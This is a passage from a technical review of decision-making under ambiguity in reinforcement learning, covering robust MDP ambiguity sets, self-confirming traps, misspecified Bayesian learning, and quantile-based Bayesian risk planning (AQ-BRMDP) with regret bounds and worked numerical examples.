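The 2025 study extends this to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with irreversible changes and infinitely many states. The agent asks for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen, and it assumes that what it has learned in one state carries over to similar ones. Its regret relative to the mentor and its number of questions both grow more slowly than $T$. But if describing a state takes $n$ numbers, the regret bound grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bound allows an average loss of 0.03 per round when $n$ is 1 and 0.53 when $n$ is 10.

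## How the set of plausible models shrinks, and where it does not

Cohen and Hutter's agent can learn about a dangerous option by watching a mentor use it. An agent without a mentor must narrow its ambiguity set with data from its own actions, and a robust agent uses that same set to choose those actions.

### From observations to an ambiguity set

A concentration inequality limits how far an average of random observations is likely to be from the true mean. For $n$ independent payoffs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true mean within

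$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the observed average with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95 per cent confidence, this radius is 0.43 after 10 observations, 0.14 after 100 and 0.04 after 1,000. Because the radius shrinks with the square root of $n$, halving it takes four times as much data.

If every payoff is either 0 or 1, the agent can use a narrower interval than the one from Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose an option has paid 1 in six of ten trials. At the 95 per cent level, Hoeffding's inequality gives a range from 0.17 to 1, and an exact binomial confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 0.88. An agent with a prior can use a credible interval, which runs from 0.31 to 0.83 if the prior is uniform, but the reliability of this interval depends on the prior.

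Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, describe two ways to turn counts into a set of transition probabilities. One method computes an exact binomial interval for the probability of each next state, and the ambiguity set contains every distribution that fits all the intervals. The other starts from the observed frequencies $\hat P$ and includes every distribution $P$ for which

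$$\sum_{s'} \big|P(s') - \hat P(s')\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,[\ln(2^m-2) - \ln \delta]}{n}}$$

where $m$ is the number of possible next states. Suppose that 100 trials of an action led to state A 60 times, to B 30 times and to C 10 times. At 95 per cent confidence for the whole distribution, the binomial intervals allow C a probability of just under 0.20, while the second method allows about 0.25. If C is the worst state, the second method gives a lower guarantee. For an action with no data at all, the set contains every distribution, so a robust planner assumes that the action always leads to the worst possible state.

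Because all the estimates must hold at once, Schnitzer and colleagues divide the permitted probability of error among them. With 400 unknown transition probabilities and a total error of 5 per cent, each estimate may fail with a probability of only 0.0125 per cent. Shrinking the Hoeffding radius to 0.1 then takes about 484 observations, compared with about 185 for a single estimate. Recomputing the interval as data arrive also raises the number needed, to about 530 if a single estimate's interval must be right at all of 1,000 successive updates.

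### An option that never gets its data

Suppose an agent can take a sure 0.5 each round or use an option whose payoffs have averaged 0.6 so far. A worst-case agent compares 0.5 with the lower end of the option's interval. If the average stays at 0.6, Hoeffding's inequality puts the lower end at 0.17 after 10 observations, 0.46 after 100, and above 0.5 after about 185, when the agent would switch to the option. But an agent with only 10 observations takes the sure 0.5 and learns nothing about the option, so the lower end stays at 0.17.

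This agent learns passively, which means it updates on whatever observations arrive without choosing any action for what it will reveal. Active learning includes choosing actions for that purpose, which is called probing. The central bank that updated its probabilities but planned as though they would never change was a passive learner, and so was the certainty-equivalent controller that applied no control and therefore never learned its gain.

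The trap affects only agents that underestimate an option, because they avoid it and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. An agent that overestimates an option will use it and discover the error. On average, avoiding an option for 1,000 rounds loses 100 if its true mean is 0.6, while collecting 185 observations of it loses 18.5 if its true mean is 0.4.

Economists study such situations as self-confirming equilibria, in which an agent's action is best given its beliefs and the results of that action never contradict those beliefs. Battigalli, Cerreia Vioglio and colleagues (2015) showed in *Self-confirming equilibrium and model uncertainty* that the set of these equilibria grows as aversion to ambiguity increases. An agent that repeats a strategy in a stable environment eventually learns the distribution of that strategy's payoffs, while the alternatives remain ambiguous.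 An ambiguity-averse agent therefore increasingly favors the familiar strategy, even if it is inferior.

In the original two-option example, an agent that ignores the value of information chooses the untried option if it gives that option a 0.6 chance of being good. If the agent instead considers every probability from 0.3 to 0.9 and plans for the worst one, it keeps choosing the sure 5 and never observes anything that could change its choice.

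Active learning makes this outcome less likely but does not rule it out. *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2019) studies an ambiguity-averse agent that plans its experiments, and finds conditions under which ambiguity aversion does not change which actions are self-confirming. Even then, ambiguity aversion tends to discourage experimentation, which makes the agent more likely to get stuck with an inferior action whose results it knows well. Epstein and Ji's agent can also choose never to sample when its ambiguity is large, so its set of plausible models never shrinks.

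### Evidence that carries over to untried situations

An ambiguity set can shrink for a situation the agent has never been in if parts of the environment behave alike in different situations. Schnitzer and colleagues use this in factored Markov decision processes, where each state has several components. In one of their examples, a computer network, the chance that a machine fails depends on whether the machines connected to it are working.

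Suppose a network has ten machines, each either working or failed, and each connected to two others. The network has 1,024 possible states, and an unfactored model needs a separate distribution over next states for each state and action. In the factored model, a machine's chance of failing depends only on its own condition and those of its two neighbors. These three machines have eight possible combinations of conditions, so the ten machines require 80 failure probabilities per action. Each transition gives the agent evidence about all ten machines, and that evidence also applies to network states the agent has never visited.

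Combining the components can reintroduce some of the excess caution of rectangular sets. Suppose one component works with a probability $p$ between 0.2 and 0.6 and another with a probability $q$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The chance that both work is at most 0.18, which requires $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.3$. The chance that only the first works is then 0.42. Simple interval arithmetic gives each combination its own range, so it allows a 0.18 chance that both work together with a 0.14 chance that only the first works, even though no values of $p$ and $q$ within their ranges produce both numbers.

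Schnitzer and colleagues exclude most of these impossible distributions with McCormick relaxations, linear constraints derived from the limits on $p$ and $q$ together. For example, neither $p - 0.2$ nor $q - 0.1$ can be negative, so their product cannot be negative, which gives a lower limit on $pq$. In the seven main test problems, this method produced the same guarantees as an exact calculation, to the precision reported. In an aircraft collision problem, it took 44 seconds, while the exact calculation took 2,536. Interval arithmetic was even faster, but it lowered the guarantee in a stock-trading problem from 25.43 to 17.60.

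Schnitzer and colleagues prove that the robust policy's computed value is a valid guarantee in factored models too. They ran their tests at a 99.99 per cent confidence level. In the aircraft problem, a method that ignored the factored structure needed a million simulated runs to reach a guarantee that factored learning with McCormick relaxations reached after 60,000.

A separate, optimistic policy collected these data by choosing the actions that were best under the most favourable model in the current set, and the robust policy was then computed from the results. This arrangement avoids the passive-learning trap, but every simulated run restarted from the same initial state, so a harmful trial could not prevent later ones. The guarantee is valid for any sampling method, but it could remain very low if the sampler avoided unfamiliar actions.

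### Updating, contraction and replanning

In *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*, Choi and Li (2025) let the robust planner collect its own data. Their simulated surveillance aircraft moves around a network of locations. Each location has one type of threat from a short list, but the aircraft does not know which. The aircraft alternates between moving and sensing. At each location, it chooses among several sensing actions, which differ in how much information they gather and how likely they are to get it detected.

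The planner starts with every threat type in every location's set. After sensing a location, it updates the probabilities of the threat types there by Bayes' rule and removes any type whose probability has fallen below a threshold. If one type becomes probable enough, the planner removes all the others. It then solves the robust Bellman equation again with the smaller set. The sets for locations it has not sensed stay the same.

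Choi and Li compare the robust value with the value of a nominal plan, which assumes the most probable threat type at each location. The two values differ by at most

$$\frac{\Delta_r + \gamma M \Delta_P}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_P$ are the largest differences in rewards and transition probabilities between the most probable type and any other type still in the set, and $M$ is an upper limit on the size of the values. With a discount factor of 0.98, if the remaining types differ only in rewards and by at most 0.1, the two values are within 5 of each other. When each set contains only the true type, the robust and nominal plans have the same value.

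This agreement depends on the list containing the true type and on the aircraft sensing every location until the data identify that type. Choi and Li also prove that the robust value is a lower bound on the policy's expected performance as long as every set still contains the true type. The sets never grow, so the planner cannot correct a wrong elimination. If it settled on a type at a probability of 0.95 in each of 12 independent locations, the chance of at least one mistake could reach 46 per cent.

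The main experiment had 12 locations, three threat types and four sensing actions. Choi and Li ran each planner 100 times for 2,000 steps. The fixed robust planner kept all three types in every set throughout.

| Planner | Reward from observations | Exposures | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive robust | 5,882 | 39 | 9,861 |
| Nominal | 6,780 | 241 | −7,782 |
| Fixed robust | 1,488 | 90 | 191 |

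The adaptive planner's sets shrank quickly over the first 500 steps and eventually contained only the true type at every location. Its aircraft was exposed less often than the fixed robust planner's, even though the fixed planner guarded against more threats. Each threat type had a different best sensing action, so knowing the type let the aircraft gather more information at lower risk.

The aircraft collected the data because the planners received a bonus for visiting neglected locations. The bonus grows with the time since the last visit. With the settings in this experiment, it exceeds the immediate penalty for exposure after about 55 steps, even when exposure is certain, so the aircraft has a reason to return to a location that looks dangerous. All three planners received the bonus, so the difference between the two robust planners comes from the shrinking sets. The bonus also counts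 towards total reward, which makes the adaptive planner's total higher than its reward from observations, so the number of exposures is a better measure of its advantage.

The bonus is also a crude substitute for the value of information, because it rewards a visit even when the planner already knows the location's threat type. The planner needs a substitute because the robust Bellman equation assigns no value to learning.

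A short list of models makes learning much faster than the square-root law suggests, at the risk that none of the listed models is right. Suppose the option in the earlier example pays 1 with probability either 0.4 or 0.6, and otherwise nothing. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. If the two possibilities are equally likely at first and 60 per cent of trials succeed, the probability of the 0.4 model falls below 5 per cent after 40 observations, whereas the Hoeffding bound takes 185 to pass 0.5.

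### When ambiguity disappears

An agent may still face ambiguity even with unlimited data. In 2002, Massimo Marinacci studied an agent that holds several priors over an urn's composition and repeatedly draws balls from the urn with replacement. If every prior gives the true composition a positive probability, all the posteriors concentrate on it and the ambiguity disappears.

When a set of priors covers a continuous range, the estimates they produce can converge quickly. Suppose an agent uses beta priors for an option's chance of success, with both parameters anywhere between 1 and 10. After six successes in ten trials, the estimated chance of another success ranges from 0.33 to 0.76, depending on the prior. After 600 successes in 1,000 trials, it ranges from 0.594 to 0.603. The width of this range is $9/(n+11)$, which shrinks roughly as $1/n$, faster than a confidence interval. An agent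 that guards only against a badly chosen prior therefore becomes confident sooner than one that guards against every success rate in a credible interval.

Zimper and Ma (2017), in *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity*, showed that ambiguity can persist even with a single fixed urn. They wanted to explain experiments in which people kept violating Savage's sure-thing principle, as Ellsberg-style choices do. Their agent keeps only the priors whose match with the truth is close enough to the best available, and a "stubbornness" parameter sets how close it must be. A more stubborn agent keeps more priors and so faces more ambiguity in the long run.

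### When the true model is missing

An agent's posteriors can agree and still be wrong. Marinacci and Massari (2019), in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*, proved that ambiguity disappears even when the true model is missing from the agent's list, provided the data single out one listed model as the most accurate. In one of their examples, the agent believes that the chance of drawing a white ball is either 1/3 or 2/3. One of its priors treats the two values as equally likely, and the other assigns probability 3/4 to the value 2/3.

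If the true chance is 0.6, both posteriors settle on 2/3, the closer of the two candidate values. The agent then has no ambiguity left, but its estimate is wrong. Offered a choice between a sure 0.65 and a bet that pays 1 on white, it would take the bet and earn 0.05 less per round on average than the sure payment. Worst-case reasoning does not protect the agent, because the bet looks better under both posteriors.

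If the true chance is 1/2, the two models fit equally well on average and the ambiguity never disappears. Whenever the agent has seen equal numbers of white and red balls, the posteriors return to the priors. One prior then gives white a probability of 0.50 and the other gives it 0.58, and this keeps happening however many balls the agent has seen.

Ambiguity also persists about outcomes that never occur. Suppose two models both give colour A a probability of 1/2, but one gives B a probability of 3/8 and C 1/8, and the other swaps the probabilities of B and C. If every ball drawn is A, the two models always fit equally well. A prior that gives the first model a probability of 0.3 then keeps the estimated chance of B at 0.2, while a prior that gives it 0.7 keeps the estimate at 0.3. The decoys that can trap a greedy rule persist for the same reason.

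A wider range of models removes some of these failures. Massari and Newton (2020) proved in *When does ambiguity fade away?* that if an agent's priors cover every parameter value in a standard family of distributions, the posteriors eventually agree on any sequence of observations for which the best-fitting parameter stays within fixed limits. But the whole family can still be wrong. Massari (2020) found in *Ambiguity, Robust Statistics, and Raiffa's Critique* that learning with several priors protects against wrong models better than ordinary Bayesian learning but does not remove the danger. In some problems, an ambiguity-averse agent repeatedly chooses ambiguous bets even though bets with known odds would earn more on average.

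Lanzani found that if an agent's distrust of its models depends on how well they explain the data, its behaviour can cycle as that distrust rises and falls.

### When the environment keeps changing

An agent may also believe that part of its environment changes in ways it cannot learn. In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider (2007) compare two versions of an urn with five balls. A coin toss decides whether one ball is black or white. The agent knows that the other four include at least one ball of each colour. In the first version, the urn never changes. In the second, the ball whose colour was decided by the coin toss stays the same, but a new administrator replaces the other four before every draw.

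Suppose 60 per cent of a long series of draws are black. With the fixed urn, the agent concludes that three of the five balls are black and values a bet on black at 0.6. With the changing urn, the agent becomes confident that the coin-toss ball is black, but the next administrator may add one to three more black balls. The chance of black therefore remains between 0.4 and 0.8, and a worst-case agent values the bet at 0.4 however many draws it has seen.

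Epstein and Schneider model this with a set of likelihoods, which represent different ways the same underlying facts could produce the data. The agent keeps a combination of a prior and a sequence of likelihoods only if the probability it gives to the data is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the probability under the best-fitting combination. The agent repeats this test after every observation, so a discarded combination can return, and a surprising draw can enlarge the set of retained combinations.

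In their application to stock returns, the range of plausible average monthly returns is

$$\bar r_t \pm \Big(\bar\lambda + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln\alpha}}{\sqrt{t}}\Big)$$

where $\bar r_t$ is the average return over $t$ months, $\sigma$ is the volatility of monthly returns and $\bar\lambda$ limits the effect of factors the investor cannot learn about. With a volatility of 5.5 per cent and $\alpha = 0.1$, the second term is 3.4 percentage points after one year, 1.1 after ten years and 0.34 after a hundred. The first term never shrinks. As the range narrows, an ambiguity-averse investor with logarithmic utility tends to put more into stocks. In the same model, a Bayesian investor's share of stocks depends on the average return but not on the length of the record.

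A permanent term of this kind can prevent an option from ever being chosen. In the example with an observed average of 0.6 and a sure 0.5, adding 0.05 to the Hoeffding radius raises the number of observations needed from about 185 to about 738. If the permanent term is 0.1 or more, no amount of data is enough.

*Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty* (2022) examines an agent that averages its signals before updating. The agent learns the truth if only the signals' variances are unknown, even if the variance differs from one signal to the next. If the means are also ambiguous, several possibilities may remain for ever.

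An agent that wrongly assumes a stable environment faces the opposite danger, that its ambiguity may disappear when it should not. Suppose an option succeeds 80 per cent of the time for 500 rounds and 20 per cent of the time for the next 500. After these 1,000 rounds, every posterior from the beta priors described earlier puts the chance of success at about 0.50. An agent that takes the worst of these estimates would still prefer the option to a sure 0.4, although the option now averages only 0.2. Choi and Li's planner has a similar weakness, because it could not restore a threat type it had already eliminated if a location's threat changed to that type.

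The agent can adapt by using only recent data, but this limits how much it can learn. With a window of 100 observations, the Hoeffding radius never falls below 0.14. Evidence about unused options also goes out of date. Suppose an option's lower bound is 0.55 and its mean can change by up to 0.001 per round. If the agent uses a better alternative for 100 rounds, the option's lower bound falls to 0.45. If the alternative then disappears, a worst-case agent will choose a sure 0.5 over the option, though it would have chosen the option 100 rounds earlier.

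## Policies whose risk level changes as data arrive

A shrinking ambiguity set makes an agent less cautious about the options it uses, but not about the ones it avoids. An agent with a posterior can also change its attitude to the remaining uncertainty. Song and colleagues propose that it should judge actions by the pessimistic end of the posterior while data are scarce, then move towards the optimistic end, especially for actions it has neglected.

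### From a posterior to one value per action

Suppose an action leads to a state worth either 10 or 0, and the agent does not know the probability of reaching the better one. Each possible probability gives the action an expected value, so a posterior over probabilities gives a distribution over expected values. A quantile summarizes that distribution as a single number. The table shows the result for a uniform prior.

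| Trials so far | Value at level 0.1 | Value at level 0.5 | Value at level 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 10, of which 6 succeeded | 4.0 | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| 100, of which 60 succeeded | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

The attitude to risk varies across columns, and uncertainty shrinks from row to row as data accumulate. An agent that uses level 0.1 and has an alternative worth 5 rejects the action after ten trials and, like the passive learner described earlier, never collects the data that would lead it to accept. If it raised its level above 0.27, it would accept the action without more data.

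In a Markov decision process, the planner applies the quantile at each step, as described earlier. Song and colleagues let the level $\alpha(s,a)$ differ between state-action pairs, and the value of the best policy then satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, q_{\alpha(s,a)}\Big[\sum_{s'} P(s')\, V(s')\Big] \Big\}$$

To compute the quantile, the planner draws many sets of transition probabilities from the posterior, finds the expected value of the next state under each, sorts the results and takes the one at the chosen level. It repeats this calculation over all states until the values converge, as with the robust Bellman equation.

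A theorem in the same paper separates the two effects algebraically. With many data, the quantile differs from the true expected value of the next state by an average of about

$$z_\alpha\, \frac{\sigma(s)}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

where $\sigma(s)$ is the standard deviation of the next state's value and $n(s)$ is the number of visits. The factor $z_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is −1.28 at level 0.1, zero at 0.5 and 0.84 at 0.8. In the example, $\sigma$ is about 4.9, so after 100 trials the penalty at level 0.1 is about 0.6, as in the table. More visits shrink the adjustment at the same rate as a confidence interval, but only a change of level can turn a penalty into a bonus.

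The theorem applies to a fixed policy evaluated on its own data, and it assumes that every state keeps receiving a share of the visits. It therefore does not cover actions the policy never takes, for which $n$ stays at zero.

Using a low quantile at every step also gives a guarantee for the whole policy. If there are $S$ states and the planner uses the level $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/S}$ throughout, then with posterior probability at least $1-\alpha$, the policy's true value is at least the computed value in every state. With 16 states, a 90 per cent guarantee needs a level as low as about 0.007, whereas a level of 0.2 guarantees only about 3 per cent. The bound is conservative, so the actual probability may be much higher.

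### The two-option example at different risk levels

In the two-option example, a trial in the first round leads to a total of $5T-3$ with probability $1-p$ and $9T$ with probability $p$. The $\alpha$-quantile is the lower total when $\alpha$ is at most $1-p$ and the higher total otherwise. Never trying the option gives $5T$, so the agent probes exactly when

$$\alpha > 1-p$$

With $p = 0.3$, it abstains at level 0.1 and probes at level 0.8, whatever the horizon.

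Conditional value at risk takes account of the horizon. The worst 80 per cent of the posterior contains all of the bad case, with probability 0.7, and 0.1 of the good case. The average over that part is

$$\frac{0.7\,(5T-3) + 0.1 \cdot 9T}{0.8} = 5.5T - 2.625$$

which exceeds $5T$ only when $T$ is greater than 5.25. In general, the agent probes when $\alpha > 1-p$ and

$$T > \frac{3(1-p)}{4(\alpha - 1 + p)}$$

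At $\alpha = 1$ the criterion is ordinary expected value, and two rounds are enough.

The quantile rule ignores both the size of the loss and the horizon. At level 0.8, the agent would try the option even in the last round, where doing so has an expected loss of 0.9, and it would still try it if a bad trial lost 1,000 instead of 3.

The same level of optimism can lead to different choices under different rules. *Feeling Optimistic?* (Beard, Butts and Gu, 2023) uses the Hurwicz criterion, which gives weight $\alpha$ to the best value consistent with the data and $1-\alpha$ to the worst. In the two-option example, an agent using this criterion probes when $\alpha$ exceeds $3/(4T+3)$. With ten rounds and $\alpha = 0.1$, it probes, while the quantile agent at the same level abstains.

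Beard and colleagues kept the attitude to ambiguity fixed during each run and varied it between runs. Their simulated boat had to reach a goal on a 40-by-40 grid with shifting winds and damaging reefs along the edge. The fully cautious setting earned noticeably less than an ambiguity-neutral planner, and the fully optimistic one took too many risks. Moderate settings earned up to about 10 per cent more than the neutral planner.

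In the two-option example, an agent with a fixed risk level below 0.7 never runs a trial. Abstaining leaves $p$ at 0.3, so the uncertainty never shrinks, and the agent will run a trial only if its risk level changes. After the trial, $p$ is 0 or 1, and the risk level no longer affects the agent's choice.

### Bayesian risk models that anticipate new data

The quantile rule belongs to a family called Bayesian risk Markov decision processes, which Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, introduced for problems with a fixed number of steps. They apply a risk measure $\rho$ to the posterior $\mu$ at each step. In terms of rewards, the recursion is

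$$V_t(s,\mu) = \max_a\; \rho_{\mu}\Big( \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\, r + V_{t+1}(s',\mu')\, \big] \Big)$$

where $\theta$ is the unknown parameter of the environment and $\mu'$ is the posterior after the next observation. As in Bayes-adaptive planning, the plan allows for what the agent will know later. Applying the risk measure step by step also makes the plan consistent over time, so the agent never wants to abandon it when new data arrive. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) extends the approach to aversion to chance as well as ignorance.

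Lin and colleagues tested conditional value at risk in a six-round betting game with stakes of up to 5 units per round. A win pays twice the stake, so betting is profitable on average if the chance of winning exceeds one third. The true chance was 0.45, but the gambler had to estimate it from past results. The table compares a gambler who averages over the worst 60 per cent of the posterior with a nominal gambler, who uses the initial estimate throughout. Each entry covers 100 sets of past results.

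| Past results | Nominal: mean gain | Nominal: variance | Risk-averse: mean gain | Risk-averse: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.88 | 54.12 | 7.83 | 14.67 |
| 10 | 6.30 | 26.46 | 8.82 | 9.92 |
| 100 | 9.45 | 9.92 | 9.26 | 7.51 |

A distributionally robust planner, which guards against the worst distribution in an ambiguity set, rarely bet and gained almost nothing. In an inventory problem with ten past observations, the average cost was 81.6 for the risk-averse planner, 84.4 for the nominal one and 99.8 for the robust one. The exact risk-averse solution took about 49 minutes to compute, compared with under three seconds for the others. An approximation of it took less than four minutes and had an average cost of 83.6.

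The betting results mix the effects of caution and learning, because only the risk-averse gambler updated the estimate during play. With ten past results, the nominal gambler refused to bet in 40 of the 100 runs and never reconsidered. The risk-averse gambler also abstained at first in those runs but later began to bet, having seen the result of every round, even without betting. The model has no dual effect, meaning that betting does not change what the gambler learns, so a cautious agent learns as fast as a bold one.

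Song and colleagues study the harder case, in which the agent observes only the transitions its own actions produce. To keep planning tractable, they hold the posterior fixed within each plan and update it only between plans. The plan therefore doesn't account for the value of information, so optimism has to drive exploration instead.

In one example, a safe action gives a reward of $c$ per round. An exploratory action gives no reward but leads to one of two states, which reveals whether the environment is good or bad. From either state, a further action leads to a permanent reward of 1 per round if the environment is good and nothing if it is bad. If $c$ is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9 and the two environments are equally likely, the safe action is worth 5 in total. An agent that anticipates learning values exploration at 6.3, because it would take the further action only in the good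 environment and the safe action in the bad one. A planner that averages over a fixed posterior still treats the environments as equally likely after the revealing observation, so it values exploration at only 4.5 and stays with the safe action.

At any level up to 0.5, the quantile planner also stays with the safe action. That action reveals nothing, so the next plan is identical, and if the environment is good, regret grows in proportion to time. Song and colleagues call this a self-confirming trap. At level 0.8, the planner values exploration at 8.1 and escapes the trap, but only because it assumes the environment is good.

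### How the level moves

The algorithm, called AQ-BRMDP, divides time into pseudo-episodes of random length. After each step, the current one continues with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise ends, so the average length is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or ten steps at a discount factor of 0.9. At the start of each pseudo-episode, the agent

1. updates its transition counts and the posterior,
2. sets a risk level for every state-action pair,
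3. solves the quantile Bellman equation with that posterior and those levels,
4. follows the resulting policy until the pseudo-episode ends.

In pseudo-episode $k$, the level for a pair is

$$\alpha_k(s,a) = \max\Big\{ 1 - \delta\, r_k(s,a)\, \frac{\ln(2k)}{\sqrt{k}},\;\; \underline{\alpha} \Big\}$$

Here $r_k(s,a)$ is the number of visits to the pair divided by the average over all pairs, counting an unvisited pair as visited once. The floor $\underline{\alpha}$ is the most cautious level the designer wants, and $\delta$ sets how strongly the level responds to the visit counts.

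At first all the counts are similar and the time factor is large, so with a sizeable $\delta$ every pair is at the floor. Later a neglected pair has a small $r_k$, and its level rises towards 1. How long that takes depends largely on $\delta$. The next table applies the schedule to the two-option example with $p = 0.3$ and 100 rounds, treating the two options as the only pairs and replanning every round. The agent tries the untried option when that option's level passes 0.7.

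| Rule | Round of the trial | Expected gain over never trying |
|---|---|---|
| Trial at once | 1 | 117.9 |
| $\delta = 0.71$ | 5 | 113.1 |
| $\delta = 5$ | 26 | 87.9 |
| $\delta = 10$ | 45 | 65.1 |

Each round of delay lowers the expected total by 1.2 with no benefit, because choosing the known option provides no information about the untried one.

In larger problems, the schedule depends much more on how often a pair has been visited relative to others than on time. With the settings Song and colleagues used in their finite-state experiments, a pair with an average number of visits would still be at the minimum level of 0.2 after all 4,500 steps, but an untried pair in their six-state problem would pass level 0.5 after roughly 110 steps. The agent therefore stays pessimistic about familiar actions, where pessimism makes little difference, and soon becomes optimistic about unfamiliar ones.

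### Regret guarantees

The guarantees assume finitely many states and actions, known rewards between 0 and 1, and independent Dirichlet priors for the transition probabilities of each pair. They concern regret averaged over the prior, and they ignore errors in computing the quantiles. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and at least $S^2A$ steps, Song and colleagues prove that regret against the best policy for the true environment is at most of order

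$$\gamma H^2 \sqrt{SAT\,\big(1 - \ln(1-\underline{\alpha})\big)} \;+\; \delta H^2 SA\sqrt{T} \;+\; H^3 SA$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the total weight on all rewards. The middle term is the price of early caution. All of the growth is at the rate $\sqrt{T}$, which is also the standard rate for algorithms that do not try to be cautious.

The proof relies on the agent eventually becoming optimistic. Each quantile is below the true expected value with posterior probability at most $1-\alpha_k(s,a)$. The sum of these probabilities over all state-action pairs is at most $\delta SA \ln(2k)/\sqrt{k}$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows. When no quantile is too low, the computed value is at least the true optimal value, and the usual argument for optimistic algorithms applies.

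They also bound regret against a robust benchmark, the best policy when the planner uses the floor level for every pair:

$$\gamma H^2 \sqrt{SAT\,\ln(1/m)} \;+\; H^3 SA$$

where $m$ is the smaller of $\underline{\alpha}$ and $1-\underline{\alpha}$. Judged by its own cautious standard, the agent therefore does not lose much by exploring.

With $\delta = 1/\sqrt{SA}$, the middle term, which comes from caution, depends on $S$, $A$ and $T$ in the same way as the leading term. The experiments used $\delta = 5$ and $\delta = 10$. In the six-state problem, which has 12 state-action pairs, $\delta = 5$ makes the middle term about 17 times larger than $\delta = 1/\sqrt{SA}$ does. The bound on the probability that a quantile is too low is then uninformative until about 720,000 pseudo-episodes have passed, compared with about 600 at the smaller setting. The main evidence for strongly cautious schedules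 is therefore experimental.

Neither bound shows that the agent loses less early on than a bolder one would. Both also measure regret from the state the agent has reached, so a permanent trap adds nothing to regret once the agent has fallen into it. Song and colleagues distinguish their problem from safe exploration for a similar reason. They address the danger of acting on poor estimates, which fades with data, not hazards that remain when the environment is known.

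### Tests on a river and a frozen lake

The finite-state experiments compared AQ-BRMDP with planners at fixed risk levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and with posterior sampling, which draws one environment from the posterior in each pseudo-episode and acts as if it were the true one. The floor was 0.2, and each result is the average of 100 runs.

RiverSwim is a chain of 6 or 10 states in which the agent starts at the left. Moving left always works, but moving right, against the current, sometimes fails. The reward is 0.005 per step near the start and much larger at the far end. AQ-BRMDP reached the far end sooner than posterior sampling and had lower regret in both versions. In the six-state chain, the planner at level 0.1 stayed near the start and had the highest regret of the fixed-level planners, while the one at 0.5 reached the far end more often. In the ten-state chain, all three fixed-level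 planners stayed near the start, and their regret grew roughly in proportion to time.

The frozen lake problem tests the opposite danger. The agent crosses a slippery four-by-four grid to a goal that pays 1. A shortcut drops it into a hole with probability 0.7 in one version and 0.9 in the other, and each attempt to climb out succeeds with probability 0.2. Every quantile planner had lower regret than posterior sampling, which sometimes drew an environment in which the shortcut looked safe. Quantile level 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but 0.1 could be worse than 0.3. AQ-BRMDP had lower regret than posterior sampling against both the true and the robust benchmark. Its policies generally had the highest value at the 0.1-quantile of the posterior, which measures robustness directly.

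These results support using a risk level that is low for some actions and high for others. They do not show that the level has to change over time, because no planner used a fixed level above 0.5, and such a planner might also have crossed the river.

Song and colleagues also varied $\delta$ on a lake without the shortcut. Final regret was 297 at $\delta = 5$, 291 at 10 and 288 at 15, so more early caution did not increase regret there, although the theoretical bound rises with $\delta$. In a version of the lake with continuous positions and a neural network for the values, AQ-BRMDP again had lower regret than posterior sampling. AQ-BRMDP took 21.2 minutes per run and posterior sampling took 5.5, mostly because of the quantile calculations in AQ-BRMDP.

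### Adding an exploration bonus to a robust value

Several online algorithms for robust planning instead compute a cautious value for each action and add a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a predecessor of the quantile method, uses conditional value at risk. Its computed value is below the true one on average and converges to it as data arrive. According to Song and colleagues, its regret analysis also needs such a bonus.

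They object that the bonus is largest when data are fewest, which is exactly when the agent most needs protection. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that caution subtracts $c/\sqrt{n}$ from an action's estimated value after $n$ visits and the bonus adds $b/\sqrt{n}$. The net adjustment is

$$\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{n}}$$

and its sign is the same for every $n$. If $b$ is larger than $c$, the agent is optimistic from the first step. If $b$ is smaller, the agent is pessimistic for ever. To be cautious first and exploratory later, it needs a coefficient that changes with time, which is the role of the moving level in AQ-BRMDP.

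Song and colleagues' objection is weaker against the many robust methods that use the bonus to learn which policy is best in the worst case, since a few risky steps during training may be acceptable for that purpose. The objection also fails when the agent is cautious about random outcomes rather than about what it doesn't know. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) adds a bonus for poorly known actions to a criterion that averages over the worst fraction $\tau$ of random outcomes. The bonus fades as the agent learns, but the aversion to bad luck remains. Over $K$ episodes, regret grows at most as $\sqrt{SAK}/\tau$, apart from logarithmic factors, so a stronger aversion to bad luck (a smaller $\tau$) makes the bound larger. Song and colleagues did not include any bonus-based method among their baselines, so their experiments do not test the objection.

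### The case for exploring early

An agent that learns something in the first round can use it to improve every later decision, twice as many as if it had learned it halfway through. In the two-option example, an agent that maximises expected value therefore makes its trial in the first round or not at all.

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, take this view. Their agent replaces the estimated reward $\hat r$ of each action with a weighted average,

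$$(1-w)\,\hat r + w\,E$$

where $E$ measures epistemic uncertainty about the action and the weight $w$ is $E$ divided by its maximum. If $E$ falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ from a maximum of 1, the weight on uncertainty is 1 after one visit, 0.32 after ten and 0.1 after 100. Ordinary bonus methods add a reward for uncertainty to an estimate that may be badly wrong. EUBRL lets the agent largely ignore the estimate until it is reliable.

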